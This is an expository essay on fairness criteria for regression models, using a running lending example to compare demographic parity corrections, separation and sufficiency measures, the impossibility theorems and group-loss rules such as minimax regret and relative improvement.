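Without a fairness constraint, a lender can use one regressor for every approval policy by setting the cutoff at its break-even point, the chance of repayment at which a loan neither makes nor loses money on average. The same would hold under parity if a cutoff on the best fair regressor always gave the best fair classifier. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, determine when this is true for two groups.

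In the aware setting, applying a cutoff at the break-even point to the best fair regressor always gives the best fair classifier, under a mild condition that rules out ties. In the unaware setting, where the model cannot use group when it predicts, this is true if and only if the problem is nested, meaning that as the break-even point rises, the best fair classifier only removes people from the approved set. If the problem is nested, the best fair regressor assigns each person the highest break-even point at which the best fair classifier still approves them. If it is not, a cutoff on the best fair regressor gives a worse classifier than the best fair one for at least one break-even point.

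An invented example, similar in structure to one in the paper, shows how nestedness can fail. A lender has 300 applicants in each group and knows only their occupations.

| Occupation | In group 1 | In group 2 | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welders | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Drivers | 140 | 60 | 80% |
| Nurses | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Casual workers | 60 | 140 | 10% |

Approving the welders or the drivers gives group 1 an extra 80 approvals, and approving the nurses or the casual workers gives group 2 an extra 80. To satisfy parity, the lender has to make the extra approvals equal for the two groups.

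Suppose the lender earns 60 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 40% chance of repaying. Lending to the welders would bring an expected profit of 5,000 dollars, to the drivers 8,000 and to the nurses 5,000, while lending to the casual workers would lose 6,000. The best fair policy approves the drivers and the nurses, for an expected profit of 13,000. If the lender also approved the welders, fairness would require it to approve the casual workers too, and the profit would fall to 12,000.

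Now suppose the lender earns 15 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 85 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 85%. The drivers become unprofitable, and the best fair policy approves the welders and the nurses. The lenient policy refuses the welders, while the strict one approves them. No regressor can reproduce both decisions with cutoffs at the break-even points, because its prediction for the welders would have to be both below 40% and at least 85%.

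Divol and Gaucher show that the best unaware classifier approves a person when η(x) ≥ y + κ(y)Δ(x). Here η(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the best prediction that does not use group membership, and y is the break-even point. Δ(x) measures how strongly the features suggest one group rather than the other, and κ(y) adjusts the cutoff to equalise selection rates. When y rises, κ(y) can change so much that the cutoff falls for people with an extreme Δ(x). This cannot happen in the aware setting, where Δ takes only one value per group. If the cutoff fell for one group, it would rise for the other, and the selection rates would no longer match.

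The best unaware regressor also depends only on η(x) and Δ(x), but it has no explicit formula like the one for the aware setting. It in effect estimates the group attribute it is not allowed to use, so its predictions can depend on features that are irrelevant to the outcome but informative about group.

### Allowing some difference between groups

Removing the last part of the gap between groups adds the most error. If the lender moves each prediction halfway to its corrected value, the gap at every rank halves, but the MSE rises by about 31, only a quarter of the 125 that the full correction adds.

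*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives the best regressor when the distance between two groups' predictions may not exceed a limit. At each rank, the solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups' predictions and changes only the gap between them. How it changes the gap depends on the distance.

- **Soft-thresholding.** A limit on the average absolute gap (the Wasserstein-1 distance) subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets the smaller ones to zero.
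- **Shrinkage.** A limit on the Wasserstein-2 distance multiplies every gap by the same factor.
- **Clipping.** A limit on the largest gap (the Wasserstein-∞ distance) reduces larger gaps to the limit and leaves the others alone.

In the lender's example with equally large groups, the rules have these effects:

| Rank within own group | Original gap | Average gap at most 10.8 | Wasserstein-2 distance at most 11.2 | Largest gap at most 15 |
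|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 50th percentile | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 84th percentile | 30 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 98th percentile | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

Soft-thresholding removes the gap at low ranks but leaves one of 30,000 dollars near the top. Clipping leaves the gap at the 16th percentile unchanged and more than halves it at the 98th. A lender concerned about large loans would prefer clipping, while one that mostly serves people with low incomes might prefer soft-thresholding.

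The paper's test on California incomes used 207,019 census survey records to predict the logarithm of income. Enforcing exact parity on the calibration data removed more than 90% of the Wasserstein gap between predictions for White and non-White adults in new data. It reduced R², the share of variance that the model explains, by only 0.008, from 0.582. Allowing about half the original gap recovered roughly 61% of the lost R².

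When White, Black and Asian adults were treated as separate groups, the largest gap in new data was always between Black and Asian adults, although about three quarters of the sample was White. An audit that compared each group only with White adults would have missed this gap. A simulation with three groups confirmed that small groups move more. When the gap was reduced to half its original size, the smallest group (20% of the population) moved almost three times as far as the largest (50%).

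### Moving everyone a little or some people completely

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, penalise unfairness instead of setting a limit on it. Their regressor minimises the squared distance from the best predictions plus λ times a measure of unfairness, so a larger λ brings it closer to parity. They compare two measures, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance and the total variation distance. The second is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change to match the other group's distribution, regardless of how far they would have to move.

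The Wasserstein penalty moves nearly everyone's prediction part of the way. Moving two predictions closer does not reduce the total variation penalty unless they become equal. Using this penalty therefore means pairing members of the two groups and either merging each pair's predictions or leaving both unchanged. In the aware setting with equally large groups, merging a pair increases the loss by a quarter of the squared gap between their predictions. With λ = 100, a pair at 45 and 55 would merge at 50, increasing the loss by 25. A pair at 30 and 70 would stay unchanged, because merging it would increase the loss by 400.

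Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein approach egalitarian and the total variation approach sufficientarian, after the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. The second label seems loose, because the total variation penalty does not ensure that anyone receives enough. It makes predictions identical where this adds little to the loss, and the people whose predictions it leaves unchanged may be those with the lowest ones.

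Their algorithm, FAUST, applies either penalty in the aware or unaware setting. In the unaware setting, it estimates η(x) and the probability that a person with features x belongs to each group. It then finds the optimal pairing between people whose features suggest one group and people whose features suggest the other, and calculates a corrected prediction for each person. Finally, it trains a regressor on these corrected predictions so that it can make predictions for new applicants. Guessing each person's group and applying the aware correction is simpler but generally fails to achieve parity, because a wrong guess leads to the wrong correction.

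The main experiments compared FAUST with FairReg, which searches over a grid of predictions; FRAPPÉ, which learns a correction with a neural network; and the simple method of guessing groups. They used the law school and crime data over ten random splits. Without access to group at prediction time, FAUST with the Wasserstein penalty came close to the trade-offs of the aware methods. It had better trade-offs than its competitors on Wasserstein distance and was competitive on the KS gap and total variation. FRAPPÉ became unstable under strong penalties; its error rose and it did not reach parity. On the crime data, guessing groups did worse than FairReg. FAUST ran up to 28 times faster than FairReg.

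The Wasserstein version did better than the total variation version even when total variation measured unfairness. This is surprising because each version is supposed to be optimal for its own measure. A likely reason is that only exact matches count under total variation, and these are hard to achieve when the model has to estimate everything from data. The experiments are encouraging for a lender that can't use group membership at prediction time, but the method handles only two groups and has no proven error rate yet.

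### People who lose by the correction

Parity is a property of groups, and it can make individual predictions worse. Ruf and Detyniecki raised this concern in *Implementing Fair Regression in the Real World* (2021), where they compared predictions for the same people before and after a fairness correction. In the lender's example with equal groups, predictions fall for about 98% of group 2. If a member of group 2 earns 50,000 dollars and the original model predicted this income correctly, the corrected prediction is 42,500 dollars, and the person may get a smaller loan. Predictions below 20,000 dollars also fall in group 1, the poorer group, because the common distribution has a wider spread than group 1's. For example, a prediction of 10,000 dollars becomes 5,000.

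One reply is that the original prediction may be the wrong standard. In the salary example from Chzhen and colleagues, the model predicts what the market pays, so if the market discriminates, an accurate prediction repeats the discrimination. Someone whose predicted salary falls has then lost an advantage they should not have had. This is a good reply for salaries but a weaker one for loans, because a borrower has to repay out of their actual income, even if the reasons for it are unfair.

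Partial parity reduces the harm by changing predictions less. With the largest gap limited to 15, the prediction for a group 2 member at the 84th percentile falls from 80 to 72.5 instead of 65. The choice of distance then determines whose predictions change and by how much, so a lender should look at individual changes as well as the final gap.

The aware correction also never reorders people within a group relative to the original model. Divol and Gaucher prove that every unaware regressor that satisfies parity must reorder some people within a group if the best unconstrained regressor violates parity and a person's group can never be determined with certainty from the features. They warn that this could harm highly qualified members of protected groups. Under the lenient loan policy, for example, the lender refuses 90 welders in group 1 and approves 140 drivers in the same group who are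 less likely to repay. A rule against using group at prediction time therefore forbids a correction that would preserve the original ranking within each group.

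## Conditioning on the true outcome or on the prediction

Unlike demographic parity, separation and sufficiency both use the true outcome, and a perfect regressor satisfies both. For predicted numbers, they become conditions on whole distributions:

- **Separation:** P[f(X) ≤ z | Y = y, A = a] is the same in every group, for every prediction z and outcome y.
- **Sufficiency:** P[Y ≤ y | f(X) = z, A = a] is the same in every group, for every outcome y and prediction z.

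Separation requires the predictions for people who earn 50,000 dollars to have the same distribution in each group. Sufficiency conditions on the prediction instead, so the true incomes of people predicted to earn 50,000 dollars must have the same distribution in each group.

Weaker versions of these criteria compare only averages. Balance requires the average prediction at each outcome, E[f(X) | Y = y, A = a], to be equal across groups. Calibration within groups requires the average outcome at each prediction, E[Y | f(X) = z, A = a], to be equal across groups, and a stricter form requires it to equal z. For a yes-or-no outcome, calibration is as strong as sufficiency. For incomes it is weaker, because groups can have the same average income but different distributions.

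Both definitions are hard to apply to regression because they compare people with exactly the same true outcome or exactly the same prediction. If income is continuous, the probability that someone earns exactly 50,000 dollars is zero, so the distribution of predictions at that income can only be defined as a limit over narrower and narrower income bands. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* that each true outcome may occur only once in the data. A single person has no true positive rate, and the other group may have nobody with the same outcome to compare them with. Sufficiency has the same problem because each prediction may also occur only once.

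Research on this is scattered. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that equalized odds has no existing counterpart for regression and defines one, although Berk and colleagues had discussed one eight years earlier.

### A noisy signal of income

Suppose the lender's two groups are equally large and have normally distributed incomes, with means of 40 and 60 (in thousands of dollars) and a variance of 100 in each group. Bank records give the lender a signal S, which is the true income plus normal noise with a variance of 100. The lender could predict income with the signal, with the Bayes regressor based on the signal alone, or with the Bayes regressor based on both the signal and the group.

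| | Raw signal | Bayes regressor without group | Bayes regressor with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | S | E[Y given S] | (S + group mean)/2 |
| MSE | 100 | 66 | 50 |
| Loss in group 1 / group 2 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 66 | 50 / 50 |
| Average prediction at a true income of 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 55 |
| Average true income at a prediction of 50 | 45 / 55 | 45 / 55 | 50 / 50 |

The raw signal satisfies separation, because for anyone who earns 50 it is 50 plus the same kind of noise, whichever group they are in. It fails sufficiency, because most members of group 1 earn less than 50, so a signal of 50 in that group is more likely to come from someone who earns less and had positive noise.

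The Bayes regressor that uses group membership corrects for this by averaging the signal with the group's mean income. Among people who receive the same prediction z, true incomes have a mean of z and a variance of 50 in both groups, so the regressor satisfies sufficiency. But it fails separation, because among people who earn 50, it predicts 45 on average in group 1 and 55 in group 2.

In each column, the two groups have the same loss, so comparing group losses would not reveal that each of the three regressors violates one of the criteria.

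### Sorting outcomes into bins

The simplest workaround is to choose a threshold t and calculate a true positive rate, P[f(X) ≥ t | Y ≥ t, A = a]. The weakness is that people with Y ≥ t don't all have the same outcome. With a threshold of 50, the raw signal satisfies separation exactly, yet its true positive rate is 68% in group 1 and 84% in group 2. Members of group 1 who earn more than 50 mostly earn only a little more, so noise easily pushes their signal below the threshold.

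Narrower bins reduce this distortion but contain fewer people. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, object that someone also has to choose the bin boundaries. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that for binary outcomes, checking the prediction at a finite list of cutoffs cannot prove separation either if the prediction can take infinitely many values.

### Comparing pairs of people

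Berk and colleagues avoid bins by comparing each member of group 1 with each member of group 2 and giving more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, their individual penalty is

(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²,

where i runs over group 1 and j over group 2. The group penalty squares the whole average instead of each difference:

[(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]².

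For real-valued outcomes scaled to a variance of 1, the weight is d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). This is a loose measure of similarity, since two people whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart still get a weight of 0.37.

Differences can cancel in the group penalty, so a regressor that favours group 1 at low incomes and group 2 at high incomes could have a penalty near zero. The individual penalty allows no cancelling, but it also penalises noise that affects both groups equally. For pairs with identical incomes in the lender's example, the average squared difference is 200 for the raw signal and 150 for the Bayes regressor that uses group. The individual penalty is therefore lower for the Bayes regressor, even though that regressor violates separation. The group penalty ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the raw signal and 100 for the Bayes regressor.

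A regressor that predicts the same number for everyone minimises both penalties, so a heavy penalty pushes the model towards a useless constant. In tests on six datasets, most of them with binary outcomes, the individual penalty generally reduced accuracy more than the group penalty did, and the size of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness varied a lot between datasets.

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, use the order of each pair instead of the difference. Their pairwise accuracy is

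A(i > j) = P[f(x) > f(x′) | y > y′, x in group i, x′ in group j],

the chance that the model ranks a pair correctly when the member of group i has the higher outcome. Cross-group equal opportunity requires A(1 > 2) = A(2 > 1). This needs no repeated outcomes, and methods for constraining rates in classification can enforce it, because each accuracy is a rate over pairs. The usual interpretation assumes that everyone wants a higher score (or that everyone wants a lower one). For cases where people want an accurate prediction, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest a symmetric version, which adds a group's accuracy as the higher member of a pair to its accuracy as the lower member.

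On data about 27,234 law students, with grades as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute, their constraint reduced the gap between the two accuracies from 0.30 to 0.02, and the MSE rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. On the crime data, they treated the share of Black residents as a continuous attribute and compared pairs according to which community had the larger share. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03, but the MSE rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

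These results are good for pairwise fairness, but pairwise fairness differs from separation. In the lender's example, the raw signal ranks 88% of cross-group pairs correctly when the member of group 2 earns more, but only 66% when the member of group 1 does. Pairs in which the member of group 1 earns more usually have close incomes, so noise reverses their order more often. The Bayes regressor that uses group has a much larger gap, with accuracies of 99% and 18%. Constraining the gap would therefore push a model away from that regressor, but it would not stop at separation. Pairwise accuracy also depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every predicted income would leave it unchanged.

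### Guessing the group

If separation holds, someone who already knows a person's true income learns nothing about their group from the prediction. Steinberg and colleagues turn this into a measurement by training two classifiers to guess the group, one from the outcome alone and one from the outcome and the prediction. If ρ is the probability that a classifier gives to a person's actual group, the measure is

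I(f(X); A | Y) ≈ (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)].

This estimates the conditional mutual information between prediction and group given the outcome, which is zero exactly when separation holds. For sufficiency, the second classifier in the ratio uses the prediction instead of the outcome. Dividing the estimate by the uncertainty about the group that remains once the outcome (or, for sufficiency, the prediction) is known gives a scale from 0 to 1.

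In the lender's example, people with a true income of 50 are equally likely to be in either group. The Bayes regressor that uses group gives them predictions centred on 45 in group 1 and 55 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. Guessing group 2 whenever the prediction exceeds 50 is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 50% when guessing from the raw signal.

The measure also detects differences that averages miss. In a simulation with 1,000 people, Steinberg and colleagues gave the groups' predictions different spreads, and the normalised measure for separation was 0.32, compared with about zero for fair predictions. The measure's main weakness is that a poor classifier makes a model look fair. If the second classifier can't identify the group, the predictions may contain no information about it, or the classifier may be too simple to find that information, and it is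 hard to tell which by cross-validation. A related measure, the average ratio of the two groups' densities, has the further problem that one person with a tiny estimated probability can dominate it.

A lender can also train against this measure. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) adds it to the regressor's loss as a penalty, which is lower when the predictions make the group harder to guess. The group classifier has to be refitted whenever the regressor changes. This would be slow with ordinary logistic regression, so the paper uses a least-squares classifier with an exact formula for its weights. It also traces the idea to test-fairness research from 1968 and 1971, which used partial correlations. If prediction, outcome and group were jointly normal, zero partial correlation between prediction and group given the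 outcome would be enough for separation.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves that conditional mutual information, I, limits what any auditor could find. If a function of the prediction and a function of the group both take values between −1 and 1, their average conditional covariance is at most √(2I). Because of the square root, even a value of 0.02 for I allows a covariance of 0.2. Xu's estimator counts frequencies, so it needs discrete outcomes and does not solve the lender's problem.

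### Reweighting with densities

Binary reweighting needs cells with many people in each, which incomes do not provide. Xi and Yu replace the cells' shares of the data with densities:

W(a, y) = ρ(a)ρ(y) / ρ(a, y).

They estimate the densities either by counting the people within a fixed distance or with a kernel method, which places a small bell curve on each person and adds up the curves. The estimate at each income therefore also uses people with nearby incomes, so the lender doesn't need bins, but it must still choose the distance or the width of the curves.

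In the lender's example, someone who earns 60 gets a weight of 4.2 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 2. At an income of 70, the weight in group 1 is about 28, so a few unusual people could determine much of the fitted model. After weighting, incomes have the same distribution in both groups. The group then adds no information beyond the signal, so a flexible regressor would learn to ignore it and arrive at the Bayes regressor without group, with an MSE of 66.

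Xi and Yu prove that their method achieves separation on the training data if the features are independent of group given the outcome. Under the same assumption, any regressor that does not use group satisfies separation, so the lender could get the same guarantee by leaving group out of the inputs. Reweighting therefore has to be justified by results on data where the assumption fails.

The main tests used linear regression and averaged results over 20 random splits of each dataset. The table shows the estimated conditional mutual information, with race treated as a binary attribute. Lower values are closer to separation.

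| Method | Law school: violation | Law school: MSE | Crime: violation | Crime: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.191 | 0.020 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FairReweighing, neighbour counts | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
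| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

FairReweighing came closest to separation on both datasets and lost about as much accuracy as most of the alternatives. However, none of those alternatives aims at separation in this sense. The comparison omits the penalty from Steinberg and colleagues, which is five years older than FairReweighing, even though Xi and Yu call FairReweighing the first method designed for separation in regression. A test on 5,500 photographs with attractiveness ratings was uninformative, because the neural network nearly satisfied separation without any intervention.

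Xi and Yu also extend the measure to continuous attributes such as the percentage of Black residents. Their written formula uses the prediction in one place where separation requires the true outcome. If their code does the same, the figures for continuous attributes measure sufficiency, so they are weaker evidence than those in the table.

### Is separation worth its cost?

In the lender's example, no regressor that satisfies separation can have an MSE below 66. Xu proves that if the features are independent of group given the outcome, and the groups overlap at every outcome, then a predictor with perfect separation does no better than some predictor that ignores group. Xu measures usefulness by mutual information, but the two predictors in the proof have the same joint distribution with the outcome, so they also have the same MSE. The lender's MSE is therefore 16 points higher under separation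 than with the regressor that uses group.

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) argues that this kind of sacrifice brings no benefit. Using a linear regression example, it concludes that enforcing equality given the true outcome can be counterproductive and that separation is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion". The lender's example supports this argument. The best regressor makes the best use of the information it has, but it gives a low prediction to a member of group 1 who earns 50 because it cannot distinguish this person from the many members of group 1 with the same signal and a lower income.

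Elzayn and Goldin base the case for balance on equal treatment. If income should determine the size of a loan, two people with the same income should get similar loans. They also give a reason to care about calibration. If a prediction means different things in different groups, a lender has an incentive to treat the groups differently. For example, a lender that saw a raw signal of 50 would do better to read it as 45 in group 1 and 55 in group 2.

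The disagreement is partly about whether to judge fairness by what the lender knows or by what the applicant knows. The lender knows the prediction but not the income, so sufficiency describes the risk it faces. Applicants know their own income, and separation describes how the model treats people with that income. Calling separation unhelpful in general seems too strong, because an applicant who loses a loan through a statistical pattern in their group has a real complaint even if the lender made no mistake. Both criteria treat the recorded outcome as correct, so neither can be used to detect bias in the outcome itself.

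### Why the two criteria conflict

The modern theorems about this conflict followed a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. In 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

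Their theorem concerns binary outcomes. It requires the stricter form of calibration, in which 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group, and equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version in which a score needs only to mean the same thing in both groups, whatever its numerical value, but they require separation for the whole distribution of scores. In both theorems, the two conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect.

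*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a more general theorem that uses full independence for both criteria and does not need binary outcomes. If separation and sufficiency both hold, then either the prediction and outcome are jointly independent of group, or some event in their joint distribution has probability zero. For continuous variables, one usually rules out the second case by requiring a positive joint density. The lender's raw signal meets this requirement because any signal can occur with any income in either group, so it had to fail one of the criteria.

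### When the errors cancel

Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation that also covers imperfect fairness. They use the averaged criteria and assume that the model is calibrated for the whole population, so that E[Y | f(X) = z] = z. Let π(y) be the share of people with outcome y who belong to group 2, and let m(y) be the average prediction for people with outcome y.

Total imbalance is the gap between the groups' average predictions at each outcome, multiplied by π(y)(1 − π(y)) and averaged over the population. The multiplier is large where both groups are common. Total miscalibration is the corresponding average of gaps in outcomes at each prediction. The identity is

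total imbalance + total miscalibration = Cov(π(Y), Y − m(Y)).

The right-hand side measures whether group 2 is concentrated at outcomes where the model's predictions are too low on average. To prove the identity, let G indicate membership of group 2. Then Cov(Y, G) − Cov(f(X), G) equals total miscalibration, because a model that is calibrated overall can miss part of the groups' difference in outcomes only if it is miscalibrated within groups. Also, Cov(f(X), G) equals total imbalance plus Cov(m(Y), π(Y)). Combining these two equations gives the identity.

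In the lender's example, the total is 1.1 for the Bayes regressor that uses group, all of it imbalance, and 1.6 for the Bayes regressor that does not, all of it miscalibration. The identity does not apply to the raw signal because the signal is not calibrated overall; people with a signal of 90 earn about 75 on average.

For a binary outcome, the right-hand side simplifies to the MSE times the difference in group 2's share between the two outcomes. This product is zero only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal rates, which gives the 2017 theorem. Lowering the MSE therefore always reduces the total. With more than two outcomes, both π(y) and the average error y − m(y) can vary while their covariance is zero.

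In an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the lender knows only whether someone earns more than 50. The best prediction is 25 for the lower half and 75 for the upper half. Group 2 makes up 10% of people at every income in the lower half and 90% at every income in the upper half, so the average income is 30 in group 1 and 70 in group 2. Within each half, the errors run from −25 to 25 and average zero, while group 2's share is constant, so the errors cancel in the covariance.

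Both criteria hold here, even in their full versions. People with the same income all get the same prediction, and among people with the same prediction, incomes have the same distribution in both groups. This doesn't contradict the general theorem, because a prediction of 25 never occurs with an income above 50.

Two conditions together restore the conflict:

- **Monotone group share.** As the outcome rises, π(y) never changes direction. It only rises or stays level, or only falls or stays level.
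- **No exaggeration of differences.** If two outcomes differ by some amount, the average predictions at those outcomes differ by no more than that amount. Mathematically, m is 1-Lipschitz.

Under the second condition, the average error y − m(y) never falls as the outcome rises. Two monotonic functions have a nonzero covariance unless one is constant. Perfect balance and calibration therefore require that either group and outcome are independent or every prediction is correct. The half-and-half example satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the average prediction jumps from 25 to 75 at an income of 50.

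The theorems differ in what they assume:

| Theorem | Outcomes | Condition given the outcome | Condition given the prediction | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Binary | Equal average predictions | Average outcome equals the prediction in each group | None |
| Matsui Smola and Smola | Binary | Equal distributions of predictions | Equal average outcomes | None |
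| General theorem in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* | Any | Equal distributions of predictions | Equal distributions of outcomes | No event with probability zero |
| Elzayn and Goldin | Any number | Equal average predictions | Equal average outcomes | Calibration overall, monotone group share, no exaggeration of differences |

Accuracy and fairness are also less closely linked in regression. Reducing the noise in predictions for people with the same outcome lowers the MSE but leaves the total violation unchanged if the average predictions stay the same. Other improvements in accuracy can even increase the total violation. Elzayn and Goldin tested their identity on four datasets, but only ones with binary outcomes. In those tests, fairness methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other.

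The two criteria probably conflict except on unusual data. Noisy predictions tend to vary less than the outcomes they predict, which makes the second condition likely, and both Bayes regressors in the lender's example satisfy both conditions. A lender can check its own data by plotting group 2's share and the average prediction against true income. If the share rises and then falls, or the average prediction jumps at an income bracket, a regressor could meet both criteria.

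## Group utility disparity when utility is a loss

Separation and sufficiency restrict the pattern of a regressor's errors. Group utility disparity concerns only the average size of the errors in each group.

To describe disparity in classification, Wang and colleagues define a group's utility u_k as its accuracy, worst-group utility as the lowest group accuracy, and maximum utility disparity (MUD) as the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. For regression, they replace accuracy with MSE, so worst-group utility becomes the highest group loss. If three groups have losses of 50, 60 and 100, the worst-group utility is 100 and the MUD is 50.

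The third number, total utility disparity, is meant to include every group. The printed formula is Σ(u_k − ū), where ū is the average over everyone. In the example, ū is 70 and the three terms are −20, −10 and 30. They add up to zero, as they always do when groups are equally large. With absolute values, the total is 60.

The published results fit only the version with absolute values. The face-photograph dataset AgeDB has two groups in a ratio of four to six. For two groups, the absolute deviations always add up to the MUD, while at this ratio the signed deviations would add up to a fifth of it. The reported total equals the MUD for all four methods tested on AgeDB. Totals tend to grow with the number of groups, so a total for 16 groups is not comparable with a total for two.

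### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy changes in steps because it depends on which side of the cutoff a score falls, whereas a loss depends on how far the score is from the true value.

Suppose every applicant would repay, so every true label is 1. A model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.99 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.51, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. Accuracy is 100% in both groups, so the MUD measured by accuracy is zero. The squared losses are 0.0001 and 0.2401, so the MUD measured by loss is 0.24.

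The loss gap reflects a real difference here. If the lender raised its cutoff to 0.6, it would refuse everyone in group 2, and if it set interest rates by score, group 2 would pay more. But if it keeps the cutoff at 0.5 and offers everyone the same terms, it treats the groups identically, and the loss gap does not affect any decision.

Groups can also have similar losses but very different accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 60 of the 100 people in group 1 would repay, compared with 40 of the 100 in group 2. If a model gave everyone a score of 0.49, the lender would refuse them all. Accuracy would be 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, but the group losses would be almost equal, at 0.252 and 0.248. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a training method that gives more weight to people with high losses. On the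 Adult data, the variance of its losses rounded to zero, but accuracy differed by 17 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups.

Predicted incomes have no built-in cutoff, but if a lender adds one, the size of the loss may not show whether the decision was right. With a cutoff of 40,000 dollars and incomes measured in thousands, predicting 150,000 for someone who earns 200,000 gives a squared loss of 2,500, although the decision is right. Predicting 39,000 for someone who earns 41,000 gives a loss of 4, and that person is wrongly refused. Group losses are therefore most informative when the lender uses the predicted amount itself, for example to set a loan limit.

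### Five rules for the same candidates

A lender that knows the loss for each group still has to decide which combination of losses is best. Suppose its two groups are equally large, and incomes average 45 in group 1 and 55 in group 2, with variances of 175 and 475. Predicting 50 for everyone gives baseline losses of 200 and 500. The lender has trained six regressors, A to F, none of which uses group membership. A gives the lowest loss it can achieve for group 1, which is 150, and F gives the lowest it can achieve for group 2, which is 240.

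The last candidate predicts 65 for everyone. This is far too high for most people, but it makes the group losses equal, because 175 + 20² and 475 + 10² are both 575.

| Regressor | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Overall loss | MUD | Larger regret | Smaller relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (50 for everyone) | 200 | 500 | 350 | 300 | 260 | 0% |
| A | 150 | 400 | 275 | 250 | 160 | 38% |
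| B | 162 | 300 | 231 | 138 | 60 | **76%** |
| C | 178 | 268 | 223 | 90 | **28** | 44% |
| D | 184 | 256 | **220** | 72 | 34 | 32% |
| E | 198 | 250 | 224 | 52 | 48 | 4% |
| F | 230 | 240 | 235 | 10 | 80 | −60% |
| 65 for everyone | 575 | 575 | 575 | **0** | 425 | −750% |

Without any fairness rule, the lender would use D, which has the lowest overall loss. Write R_g(f) for the loss of regressor f in group g, R_g\* for the lowest loss that any available regressor achieves in that group, and f₀ for the baseline. Each of the following rules then leads to a different regressor, and none leads to D:

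- **Equal losses.** Minimise the MUD. The winner is the constant 65.
- **Bounded group loss.** Require R_g(f) ≤ ζ in every group, then minimise the overall loss. With a limit ζ of 250, the winner is E.
- **Minimax.** Minimise the highest R_g(f). The winner is F.
- **Minimax regret.** Minimise the highest regret, R_g(f) − R_g\*. The winner is C, with a regret of 28 in both groups.
- **Relative improvement.** Maximise the lowest value of (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g\*), the share of the possible improvement that a group receives. The winner is B, with 76% in group 1 and 77% in group 2.

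Minimax is equivalent to bounded group loss with the strictest limit that any candidate can meet. If the lender lowers the limit ζ from 260 to 250 and then to 240, its choice moves from D to E to F. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same connection through duality, and they also let the limit differ between groups. If the lender sets a limit of 230, no candidate qualifies. Agarwal and colleagues interpret such a failure as a sign that the lender needs more data about the affected group or more informative features.

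Minimax does not adjust for how hard each group is to predict. No model the lender has trained brings group 2's loss below 240, yet under minimax the lender would choose F over E, raising group 1's loss by 32 to lower group 2's by 10. Regret adjusts for this difficulty by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) object that regret still treats one unit of loss as equally important in every group. In the table, a regressor can improve on the baseline by at most 50 in group 1 and 260 in group 2. C achieves only 44% of the possible improvement in group 1, but 89% in group 2.

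Their real example predicts the logarithm of income from age for workers in North Dakota, using 2018 census survey data. Non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain over the baseline as white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers were worse off than with the baseline. Maximising the smaller relative improvement gave both groups 57%. This example is extreme, but when Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by sex or race, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26% of them.

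If the baseline is among the candidates, choosing by relative improvement guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline. The baseline scores 0% in every group, so the winner must score at least 0% in each. The rule is also scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying one group's losses by a constant does not change which model is chosen. Han and colleagues show that, for two groups, it is the only scale-invariant rule that also treats groups symmetrically, never wastes a possible improvement, and never harms a group when better models become available for it. They derive this from bargaining theory, treating each group as a player who falls back on the baseline if there is no agreement.

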